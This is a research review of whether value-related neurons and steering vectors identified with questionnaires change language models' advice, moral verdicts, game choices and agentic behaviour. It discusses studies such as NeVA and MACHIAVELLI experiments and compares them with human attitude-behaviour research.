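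Subbiah and colleagues then used the vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many effects changed considerably, and more shrank in the summaries than in the emails. In both models, second-person writing and headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger. They suggest that the vectors partly capture how a feature appears in a particular task, and that it is harder to make models add style to an impersonal text such as a summary.

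The size of the changes is uncertain because GPT-4.1-mini scored the simple questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A stricter judge could make an effect look smaller.

The study provides a useful comparison, although it does not examine values or use questionnaires. Suppose an edit found with PVQ items has half as much effect on advice about jobs as on those items. That loss would be weak evidence of a problem with questionnaires if an edit found with advice about housing also lost half its effect on advice about jobs. Researchers would need both figures to tell a problem with questionnaires from the loss that ordinarily comes with changing tasks.

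When Subbiah and colleagues also applied two vectors at once, using several methods, average expression of the two features fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone. If values behave similarly, a developer who strengthened security and achievement together could not predict the model's advice from the separate effects of each edit.

### Neurons that change advice

The strongest evidence that neuron edits can affect advice comes from NeVA, the method in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. NeVA uses short scenarios rather than survey items, with 100 pairs for each of Schwartz's ten values. The two scenarios in a pair have similar settings. In one published pair, a school principal either introduces an anti-bullying programme to create a secure environment or decides against it because she thinks pupils should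 handle conflicts themselves.

For every layer, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds of scenario apart from the residual stream at the last token. They kept only layers where the probe was more than 95% accurate on pairs held back from training. The probe's weights W give a direction for the value. They compared it with each neuron's column v using the cosine

s = (v · W) / (|v| |W|)

which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The neurons with the largest positive or negative s were the value neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers selected 3% of the neurons in each layer they edited, or about 430, and worked only in layers 11 to 26.

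The edit takes account of the sign of the neuron's activation a, which can be negative in this model:

a′ = a · (1 + sign(a) · sign(s) · β)

With the usual β of 0.9, there are four cases:

| The neuron's column points | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the value | 2 | 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 |
| Towards the value | −0.5 | −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05 |
| Against the value | 2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
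| Against the value | −0.5 | −0.5 × 1.9 = −0.95 |

A negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output, so the output moves towards the value in all four cases. The shift grows with the neuron's activity and is zero for an inactive neuron, as with ValueLocate's multiplication.

The researchers tested the edit on 100 open-ended questions for each value. Many ask for advice about a third person, such as whether Hannah should try to become a partner at her firm instead of making a career change that excites her. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer favoured the value. For achievement, the edit raised the share of answers that did from 6% to 52%. ConVA, an earlier method that adds the probe's direction to the whole layer and calculates a strength for each prompt, reached 28%. The researchers left out ConVA's gate in this comparison so that the method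 would act on every prompt.

NeVA had the highest success rate for all ten values in this model, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.7% to 64.1%. Editing the same number of random neurons barely changed the success rate, so the effect depended on which neurons the researchers chose.

In the published answers, the advice itself changed. When asked whether Ava should take a celebrity chef's cooking class instead of a community workshop, the models steered with other methods said it depended on her interests, while the model with edited hedonism neurons recommended the class as a treat she deserved.

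The success rates are hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to count any answer that tried to weigh pros and cons as a failure. Unedited chat models often answer this way, which may be why the success rate before editing was only 6%. An edit could raise that rate by strengthening the model's preference for achievement or by making it stop weighing both sides. For the woman at the insurance company, the second effect could turn a balanced list into firm advice to stay, even if the model's preference for security had not changed.

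In the published examples, "yes" is always the answer that favours the value, which makes a leaning towards security hard to tell from a tendency to say yes. Asking each question both ways, for example whether the woman should stay and whether she should leave, would separate the two.

### Leakage to other values

The NeVA researchers also measured value leakage, an unintended rise in one value when they edit for another. They divide the rise by how much the same method can raise that value when it is the target:

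leakage from i to j = (rise in j when editing for i) / (rise in j when editing for j)

A ratio of 1 means that editing for the wrong value works as well as editing for the right one. The researchers count decreases as zero, so the measure doesn't capture cases where strengthening one value weakens another. They report that the ratio averaged 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA over all 90 pairs of different values, a 40% reduction. The individual ratios published for NeVA do average 0.402, but those for ConVA average about 0.58, so NeVA's reduction is about 30%.

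A lower ratio also doesn't necessarily mean less leakage, because NeVA changes each target value more, which makes the denominator larger. Editing for security gave a leakage ratio to achievement of 0.80 with NeVA and 1.09 with ConVA. But NeVA can raise achievement by 46 percentage points when it targets achievement, and ConVA by only about 22, so the security edit raised achievement by about 37 points with NeVA and 24 with ConVA.

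The edits may mostly make the model one-sided or more inclined to say yes, in which case they should raise success on questions about every value. Editing the hedonism neurons had almost no effect on the other nine values. Editing the security neurons, however, raised all of the other nine except stimulation, including self-direction, which is opposite security on Schwartz's circle. So the evidence that NeVA found neurons for a particular value is good for hedonism and much weaker for security. A model with edited security neurons might well advise the woman more firmly, but if she asked whether she should join the start-up, it might simply say yes.

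Even for hedonism, the experiment does not show whether neurons found with a survey would do the same. NeVA's neurons came from scenarios about people's decisions, and the test questions were on the same subject and from the same dataset. The researchers did not give the edited models a questionnaire. With little change to their method, a researcher could test survey-based neurons by training the probe on PVQ portraits and their opposites, selecting neurons with the same cosine rule, and asking the same 1,000 questions. Any drop in success compared with the scenario-based neurons would be due to the material used for the search.

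### General and topic-specific neurons

Advice covers many topics, so it also matters how widely a set of neurons acts. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* offers evidence from politics. The researchers fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics, including crime, immigration and science. They then measured how much each neuron's activation differed between the two versions while the models processed the same answer:

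D = √(average over tokens of (a_right − a_left)²)

For each of the six topics, they selected about the top 5% of neurons by this score. They called neurons selected for all six topics general (about 4.35% of all neurons) and the other selected neurons topic-specific (about 0.65%).

The researchers had the original model write short answers while they replaced the neurons' activations with those of the right-leaning version. GPT-4o-mini then classified each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. Replacing the activations of general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics, while replacing those of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic. Replacing the general neurons' activations also shifted what the model wrote in its own words about propositions from the Political Compass Test.

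The instructions called for an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective", so the model had to take a side. The edit might have less effect on a neutral request. Most of the neurons were in the topmost layers, where activations reflect all of the fine-tuned model's earlier computation. Copying these activations into the original model shows that they carry a political stance, but the stance may arise in earlier layers.

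Almost nine in ten of the neurons selected for a topic were general, perhaps because the models represent political leaning mostly as one thing. The overlap between topics might also have causes unrelated to politics. D is larger for neurons whose activations vary a lot on any text, and fine-tuning might change many of the same neurons whatever the subject. Comparing versions fine-tuned on a non-political contrast, such as formal and informal writing, would show how many of the general neurons are related to politics.

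A training experiment gives some support to the political explanation. Fine-tuning a model to lean right on one topic also shifts its stance on the others. When the researchers froze the general neurons during this training in Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of these unintended shifts fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on average, while freezing random neurons did not reduce it. The general neurons seem to help spread a stance between topics, although about two-thirds of the effect remained when they were frozen.

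Security neurons might be divided in a similar way. Some could affect advice on jobs, housing and travel, while others respond only to physical danger and have no effect on career advice. A short questionnaire cannot easily distinguish the two kinds, since even the 57-item PVQ has only three portraits for each value. Neurons that respond to all three may still respond only to the few topics those portraits mention.

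## Transfer to dilemmas, role-play and tasks of several steps

Besides advice, a value might affect how a model judges other people's conflicts, what it chooses in a game or how it handles a long task. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, by Nie, Mai and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether a change made with survey items carries over to such behaviour. The study changes a model's weights or, for comparison, adds whole steering vectors, but does not alter selected neurons. It can therefore show that survey ratings and other judgments are linked inside a model, but not that particular neurons govern both.

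### From survey ratings to moral verdicts

Nie and colleagues wrote 594 first-person statements about Schwartz's ten values and combined them with differently worded rating questions. They recorded each model's usual rating of each statement, from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they changed the ratings for its statements to 1, kept the other ratings, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the result. They fine-tuned a control copy the same way on the unchanged ratings, so practice at answering surveys cannot explain a difference between the two copies.

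The training carried over to statements the models had not seen. In Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, ratings for the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings for other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The main test outside the survey used posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts to expect from someone who cares a great deal about that value and from someone who cares little. In one example, the poster has only recently paid off debts and refuses to lend a close friend a large sum. Someone who puts security first would find the refusal reasonable, while someone who doesn't might blame the poster. Two annotators checked 290 of the labels and mostly found them reasonable.

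The researchers calculated the probability that each copy of the model gave to three verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, or neutral. They then compared the trained copy with the control using a measure called Probability Gain. It adds any increase in the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, subtracts any increase in the opposite verdict, and adds half of any increase in the remaining one. For the post about the loan, with invented probabilities, it works like this:

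| Verdict | Weight | Control | Trained to rate security low | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | −1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Neutral | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| At fault | +1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Probability Gain | | | | 0.35, or 35% |

The measure counts probability twice when it moves directly from one verdict to its opposite, so a gain of 10% can mean that only five percentage points moved from "not at fault" to "at fault".

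The average gains were 5.08% for Falcon, 10.58% for Llama and 18.50% for Qwen. Each cell below shows how many points the survey rating fell, followed by the Probability Gain. Stimulation, hedonism and tradition are missing because few posts were about them.

| Value | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.84 / 12.51% | 2.37 / 25.62% | 2.96 / 8.72% |
| Achievement | 3.02 / 13.66% | 3.30 / 19.21% | 2.60 / 39.58% |
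| Power | 1.50 / −0.87% | 1.57 / 7.43% | 1.86 / 5.35% |
| Security | 2.76 / 10.64% | 3.07 / 12.35% | 2.99 / 60.66% |
| Conformity | 2.32 / −3.58% | 1.88 / −2.39% | 3.13 / −3.04% |
| Benevolence | 2.58 / 3.48% | 3.57 / 9.04% | 3.53 / 13.98% |
| Universalism | 3.22 / 3.62% | 2.66 / 8.17% | 3.32 / 14.55% |

Five values transferred in all three models. Training only on ratings changed how the models judged conflicts that involve no rating scale, which is hard to explain by answering style alone. But the size of the effect varied greatly. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, which would be about 9.5% without it.

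The fall in the ratings also predicted the change in the verdicts poorly. Qwen's rating of conformity fell slightly further than its rating of security, yet its verdicts on conformity moved a little in the opposite direction to the one expected. Hedonism ratings fell by no more than 0.58 points in any model, and not at all in Falcon, but the verdicts on the 20 hedonism posts still shifted by 8 to 18% in the expected direction. Twenty posts are too few to prove much, but the result raises the possibility that training changed the models' verdicts in some way unrelated to the target value.

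Nie and colleagues report each trained copy's verdicts only for posts about its own target value, so the gains may not be specific to that value. A general tendency to blame the poster more, for example, would produce gains wherever blame is the expected verdict. Running the security copy on posts about benevolence or achievement would show how much of its large gain is specific to security.

Raising a value had less effect than lowering it. Training the models to rate a value at 6 moved their verdicts in the intended direction by 0.61% in Falcon, 3.61% in Llama and 2.11% in Qwen. Most ratings were already high, so there was less room to raise them. The difference matters for neuron research, which mostly tries to strengthen values.

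The models gave their verdicts by assigning probabilities to three fixed labels. They did not explain a judgment or advise anyone, so even the verdicts are not open-ended behaviour. Nie and colleagues list advice and dialogue as future work.

### Why conformity failed

The researchers suspected that the wording of the conformity statements was the cause. About 75% of them contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained action words such as "choose" or "pursue". For most other values, the proportions were roughly reversed.

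To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as things the speaker actively does. For three values that had transferred well, it did the opposite. "Establishing my own goals in education", for example, became a statement that clear personal goals are important. The researchers then repeated the training. These are the gains before and after rewriting:

| Value | New wording | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
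|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | More active | −3.58% → 3.55% | −2.39% → 2.81% | −3.04% → 2.03% |
| Benevolence | Less active | 3.48% → −0.57% | 9.04% → 1.32% | 13.98% → 10.36% |
| Universalism | Less active | 3.62% → −0.22% | 8.17% → 2.16% | 14.55% → −11.76% |

The third value, self-direction, also transferred less in every model, and in Qwen its gain fell from 8.72% to 0.33%. All the changes went in the predicted direction, so wording matters in this setting.

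It is less clear which feature of the wording matters. Nie and colleagues describe the contrast as action versus constraint, but their instructions for the less active versions asked for static phrases such as "X matters to me", which remove the action without adding a constraint. Security also fits their explanation poorly. Even without conformity, about 48% of conservation statements (those on security and tradition) contain constraint words, compared with under 19% in each of the other three groups. Yet security produced the largest gain in Qwen and substantial gains in the other two models.

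Falcon's conformity result also depends on the scoring. When the researchers gave no credit for the third verdict, the original gain changed from −3.58% to +1.69%. The gain remained negative in the other two models, although it was close to zero in Qwen.

### Steering vectors from the same statements

Nie and colleagues also made a comparison that is closer to an intervention on activations. A language model wrote a counterpart to each survey statement with an opposing outlook. They ran the unmodified models on both versions, subtracted the average activation for the original statements from the average for the opposing ones, and added the difference while the model judged the Reddit posts. They tried this in the residual stream and in a layer's attention output.

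On average, the vectors hardly changed the verdicts. Gains ranged from −0.75% to 1.18% across the three models and both positions, compared with 5 to 18% for fine-tuning. At first sight, the vectors' effect does not seem to transfer from surveys to judgments.

A failure to transfer would require the vectors to have changed the survey ratings, and the paper does not report whether they did. For each value, the researchers chose the layer where the vector produced the largest average shift towards low ratings on survey questions not used to build it. But they give neither the size of that shift nor the steering strength, and their tables of survey results cover only the fine-tuned models. The near-zero result would be strong evidence against transfer if the vectors lowered ratings by two points, but not if they lowered them by a tenth of a point, because there would have been almost no effect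 to transfer.

The averages also hide larger effects that partly cancel out. In Llama, adding vectors to the residual stream gave a gain of 7.28% for self-direction and 4.99% for universalism, but −5.12% for security and −15.75% for achievement. For achievement, the gain was negative in all three models and at both positions, so the vectors pushed the verdicts towards the value they were meant to weaken. This may be because the instructions for writing the opposing statements ruled out direct negation. The opposite of ambition could therefore be contentment or concern for others, and the vector would then encode that outlook as well.

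### From moral scenarios to ratings

Yu and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, using short moral scenarios to shift ratings on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their experiments with sparse features are closer to neuron editing than their main steering tests are. For each foundation, they picked the ten features whose output directions best matched the foundation's steering vector, much as some methods pick neurons by their columns, and steered with the sum of those directions. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, ratings responded more strongly to this sum than to the original vector. However, the sum is a fixed vector that acts whether or not the ten features are active. At full strength, it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU by about 3.4 points.

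The researchers also tested transfer between theories by building a vector that points from authority to care and measuring its effect on answers to the PVQ. According to moral psychology, a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across 14 models, 64 of 84 results for these four values and the two higher-order groups they belong to had the predicted sign. The six outcomes overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would be. On a question about political ideology, only four of the 14 models moved as predicted.

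The shifts on the PVQ were also small. The steepest in the predicted direction, for conformity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, came to about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale at the greatest strength used. The direction of the effect therefore transfers between questionnaires better than its size.

Yu and colleagues ran Reddit posts through the models too. Posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to score higher along that foundation's direction. But the models only read the posts and gave no verdict, so the result only concerns whether they recognise the foundations. Giving the steered models the AITA posts would be an easy next test.

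### Choices in short scenarios

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, had steered models make choices. They used their own list of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, and trained a probe for each on abstract passages about it. To steer the models, they added a probe's direction to the MLP output of a layer. They did this in six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters.

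The steered models judged whether abstract passages and concrete events were related to the value, and chose between two actions, such as a treasure hunt and a piano class. Steering shifted their choices and their judgments about events, but not their judgments about abstract passages. For equality in Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the option that fitted the value started near 50% and rose or fell with the steering strength.

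This is some evidence that survey findings transfer, because a direction learned from general statements about a value affected concrete choices. But some of the effect could arise because the direction makes discovery and adventure more prominent, which might favour a treasure hunt without making the model more curious in general.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors that steering cannot move. A simpler explanation is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract passages. The researchers removed events and decisions with very one-sided answers, but abstract passages with such answers remained. They acknowledge that steering mainly affects intermediate cases. The models also judged only whether an abstract passage was about a value, so the result does not imply that their ratings of the value's importance would stay fixed.

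Choices in economic games are easier to score because the model has to name an amount of money. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be altruistic or selfish, and built a steering vector from the difference in activations between the two conditions. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with the altruism vector at a strength of 3.

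Mild steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in that direction increased its offers in two of the games.

Steering with a vector for forgiveness made the model's language more forgiving but its choices less so. In a trust game where the other player had previously betrayed the model, steering made it write about rebuilding confidence, and GPT-4.1-mini rated its replies as more forgiving. However, the model also became more cautious and sent less money, often around $30.

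Directions that describe a model's persona do not always affect its choices. *Social Priors* (2026) used a direction built from hundreds of role and trait vectors in Qwen3-32B to push the original model towards specially trained versions of itself, and to push those versions back towards the original. The amount sent in a trust game changed by at most $0.09.

### Choices over a whole game

The model makes one decision in each dilemma or economic game but many in each MACHIAVELLI text adventure, where it reads a scene and picks a numbered action at every step. Nie and colleagues prompted the model to stay in character, complete target achievements and collect as many points as possible.

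They tested copies trained to give low ratings to achievement or power. The table shows changes relative to the control copy:

| Value trained to a low rating | Model | Game score | Power score | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Qwen3 8B | −7.30 | −3.76 | −4.95 |
| Achievement | Llama 3.1 8B | −3.08 | −2.06 | −0.54 |
| Achievement | Falcon3 7B | −9.55 | +0.61 | −1.43 |
| Power | Qwen3 8B | +6.64 | 0.00 | −2.12 |
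| Power | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.21 | +5.45 | +3.26 |
| Power | Falcon3 7B | −5.20 | −1.69 | −3.25 |

Training the models to rate achievement low reduced the game score in all three. A weaker drive to succeed could explain this, but so could becoming worse at the game or less willing to follow the instruction to win. In Llama, training on power lowered the score by 2.21 points, compared with 3.08 for achievement, so much of the fall may have nothing to do with achievement. Qwen provides better evidence because its score fell after training on achievement but rose after training on power.

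Lowering power ratings did not reliably make the models seek less power. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the survey and the benchmark measuring different things as power. Their survey statements are about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark adds up physical energy, money, social influence and effects on other characters' well-being. An agent can therefore change its power score through actions that few people would call pursuing status.

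The intervention also lowered ratings less for power, by 1.50 to 1.86 points compared with 2.60 to 3.30 for achievement, so less transfer would be expected even with a perfectly matched test. The power vectors of Han and colleagues did increase power-seeking in the same benchmark, but they came from ordinary chatbot replies, not survey statements.

### How the story affects an agent

An agent's behaviour also depends on the story around the task. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four stages, six locations and four types of action: reading, talking, testing and moving. The agent traces a disease outbreak in one game, repairs a computer fault in another and solves a theft in a mansion in the third. Three models played 1,890 sessions, and in each session the prompt assigned one of ten personas, such as a methodical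 or a sociable investigator.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. The computer game had five characters instead of seven, which may account for a little of the difference in talking. The story still had an effect when the researchers replaced the action names with neutral codes.

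Personas had a large effect within each game. In one model, success rates in the medical game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But these effects did not carry over well from one game to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one game identified them correctly only 10.4% of the time in another, where chance was 10%.

Some personas did carry over between games, especially those whose descriptions named something the agent could do. Wang and colleagues took the sociable persona, which "strongly prefers learning through conversation", and rewrote it in abstract terms. The average correlation between its behavioural profiles in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01, a drop of 95%. Most of the drop came from one pair of games, and the new version contained phrases such as "intersubjective knowledge construction", which made it harder to understand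 as well as more abstract. A second persona lost 57% of its consistency after a similar rewrite.

The result closely resembles the one for the reworded conformity statements, but the personas were only prompts, and an edit to neurons might carry over between stories better or worse than a prompt does. Still, the result shows that researchers should test the same edit in several stories, because a model with amplified security neurons could behave cautiously while searching for jobs and normally while repairing a server, even if the two tasks offered equivalent choices.

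### Steering agents that use tools

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the largest survey of steerable traits, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built steering vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored the replies from 0 to 100. Steering raised scores for nine traits that matter for agents, including autonomy, curiosity, resourcefulness and ethical conduct, by an average of only 3.78 points in Qwen and 2.42 in gpt-oss. Scores for 19 general traits, such as humour and sycophancy, rose by 21.36 points in Qwen and 11.30 in gpt-oss.

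Zeng and colleagues conclude that agentic traits are part of how these models normally work. But all nine already scored at least 70 without steering, which left limited room for an increase, and the study did not systematically steer traits downwards. The models also only answered single questions, such as how they would proceed after a teammate had stopped work because of ambiguous instructions, and did not carry out any agentic tasks. The small gains therefore do not show that steering would fail to change what an agent does.

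In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) had Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B act as an agent in 50 scenarios of up to five turns each. The model had tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user questions. Prepared tool responses kept the conditions the same across 1,800 runs. Yap trained probes for five traits on sparse autoencoder features and converted each probe into a steering vector.

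Steering with the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 reduced the model's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering only while the model read the prompt was enough to change its behaviour, but steering only while it generated its response had no detectable effect. Yap attributes this result to the model's unusual architecture. In studies of free text, by contrast, repeated steering during generation worked best. An edit that changes a written answer might therefore miss the moment when an agent commits to an action.

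Yap also found that all five vectors mainly changed whether the model acted or asked. The measures made this result more likely. An agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user and as deferential if it asked at least once, so one score is the reverse of the other. More detailed measures might reveal other differences. Even so, steering towards deference made the model ask less and act more, the opposite of what a developer would expect from the trait's name.

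The trait closest to security is risk calibration, which covers willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty. Its probe was about as predictive as the one for eagerness to use tools. But steering with the risk vector only suppressed behaviour. The model asked the user less often without doing anything else instead, and it used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering.

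An edit that makes an agent less active overall could easily be mistaken for a change in its values. If a woman at an insurance company leaves her job search to an agent whose security neurons have been edited, and the agent stops applying to start-ups, it may have become more cautious, or it may have stopped applying for jobs altogether. To distinguish the two, a test would also have to count its applications to secure employers.

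### Value neurons in agentic tasks

No published study appears to have altered neurons selected for human values while a model carried out a multi-step task. Su and colleagues' tests and those of NeVA stop at written answers. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares steering vectors with Schwartz's theory, but leaves to future work whether steering a value has more predictable effects than steering a behaviour directly.

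In two studies, "value" means how much reward or success the model can expect, as in reinforcement learning, and not a human value such as security or benevolence. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off "value neurons" harms a model's reasoning. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) edits activations associated with value while agents move through a grid or shop online.

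Researchers already have much of what they need for a first test. Han and colleagues selected value neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and ran the same model through the MACHIAVELLI games, but in the games they used only steering vectors. Repeating the games with the neurons amplified would provide evidence on whether value neurons affect behaviour in agentic tasks. To test this for neurons found through questionnaires, researchers would have to select the neurons using survey items.

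## What a failed or successful transfer would prove

Suppose researchers run that test with security neurons found through survey items. The edit raises the model's security ratings, but its advice and actions stay the same. They might then argue as follows:

1. The neurons control the model's answers to questionnaires.
2. If the neurons carried a disposition, the same edit would shift the model's choices wherever the value is at stake.
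3. The edit does not shift those choices.
4. Therefore, the neurons carry an answering style.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. If premises 2 and 3 are true, the neurons don't carry a disposition, but they could still affect the ratings in another way, such as by making the model follow instructions more closely. The argument also concerns only the edited neurons. The model might have a strong disposition towards security that depends on other neurons that researchers didn't find with the survey items.

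Premise 2 is also too strong. Social psychologists once made a similar assumption about people, which led many of them to conclude that attitudes hardly matter.

### Attitudes and behaviour in people

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was considerable in the United States, Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a Chinese couple. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) recounts that the three visited 251 hotels, restaurants and auto-camps, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of those that answered said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, so the study is weak evidence that individuals act against their stated attitudes.

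In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behaviour and found that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He saw little evidence that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do. His reasoning resembles the argument about neurons, because he expected a real attitude to show up in whatever action a researcher happened to observe.

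Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that the researchers had compared the wrong things. A general attitude can lead to different actions. One person who likes the church gives money, while another organises a picnic, so neither action alone is a good measure of the attitude. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which general attitudes to religion usually predicted single religious acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total over 100 acts.

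A standard formula shows how this can happen. If an attitude has a correlation of r with each single act, and any two acts have a correlation of c with each other, its correlation with the sum of n acts is

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With invented values of r = 0.20 and c = 0.09, the correlation rises from 0.20 for one act to 0.47 for ten and 0.64 for a hundred. Influences on only one act, such as being short of money that week, largely cancel out when the acts are summed.

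To predict a single act, researchers need an equally specific question. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only if both concern at least the same action and the same target. Frymier and Nadler describe a study of 244 women in which attitudes to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether the women used the pill over the next two years, while attitudes to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, later pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes predict behaviour substantially, especially when the two measures are equally specific.

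A question about one start-up is much more specific than a portrait of someone who values secure surroundings. Premise 2 should therefore refer to the *average* choice over a broad set of situations, as the disposition hypothesis does, and the researchers should choose those situations in advance.

Summing over many acts raises a correlation between people because it averages out other influences, but it doesn't increase the average effect of editing a model. If amplifying the neurons makes the model recommend the safe option two percentage points more often, the neurons influence its advice but don't govern it. Testing the model on a thousand messages would only measure that effect more precisely.

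Averaging may also help less with models than with people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about four traits with their average behaviour in situations based on those statements. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher ratings went with less of the behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), self-reported traits only weakly predicted behaviour in four tasks, and giving the models a persona did not reliably change what they did.

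Even a strong correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour might not reflect anything particular to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* found that a model's answers about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of only 0.02. Models seem to answer such questions partly from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The neurons that control the ratings could carry some of this knowledge, and editing them would then change how the model describes a typical assistant. An edit is still a better test than a correlation, because it compares the same model before and after a change.

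### Easy and difficult responses

The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested that LaPiere's innkeepers may have been consistent. Refusing guests by letter is easier than turning them away at the door, so someone with a moderate prejudice might refuse only by letter. Similarly, an edit might strengthen a model's leaning towards security enough to change a questionnaire rating, but not enough to change a recommendation that the facts strongly favour.

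The evidence for Campbell's explanation is mixed. In one experiment, some people agreed to donate to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but not when they had to pay. Campbell's explanation implies that these people should have had less favourable attitudes than those who agreed both times, but they did not. Later studies that ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty fit his explanation better.

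If the neurons carry a disposition, a mild edit should first change the model's advice in cases where the unedited model is almost undecided, and a stronger edit should also change it where the unedited model clearly leans towards the risky option. If the recommendations stay the same even in the nearly undecided cases, at every edit strength that leaves the text coherent, the difficulty of the choice cannot explain the failure.

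### Objections to a negative result

A defender of the disposition hypothesis can also challenge premise 3 by saying that the experiment missed a real effect. This could happen in several ways, most of which researchers can check.

**The edit may be too weak to shape a long answer.** How well steering lasts depends on the method. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to reduce expressions of doubt. This removed at least 99% of detectable doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept over 20 turns of conversation. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with a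 common older method. *DIAL* (2026) steered every token, but its concept score still fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. Training on longer contexts reduced this decline.

Making the edit stronger doesn't always solve the problem, because it can make the model repeat itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that kept the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model far along the steering vector throughout a conversation. In one of the two settings, the share of repeated four-item sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. It is better to have the model give its recommendation in the first sentence and explain it afterwards. If the edit doesn't change that sentence, the length of the answer is not the problem.

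**The prompt may override the edit.** Situations can also weaken the influence of people's attitudes on their behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* reports an average correlation between attitudes and behaviour of 0.41 at average levels of social pressure and difficulty, and 0.30 when both are one standard deviation higher. To check whether the prompt is overriding the edit in a model, researchers can repeat the test without a system prompt. Chat models would still have their trained habit of weighing both sides, so the user's message should ask for a definite recommendation.

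**Other parts of the model may compensate.** This is a serious possibility because Harada and Hamada's edits to a single layer hardly changed the model's answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added steering vectors at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. This erased the task-specific effect in all fourteen cases unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The effect depended on the added vector persisting through most of the network, where many later layers could cancel it.

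But the same edit did change the ratings, so compensation can explain the failure only if it happens when the model gives advice and not when it answers questionnaires. Researchers could test this by measuring how far the edit has moved the residual stream along the value's direction after each layer. If the shift reaches the last layers on questionnaires but disappears halfway through the network on requests for advice, that would be good evidence of compensation. If the shift survives equally well in both, the model probably doesn't use that direction to decide what to recommend.

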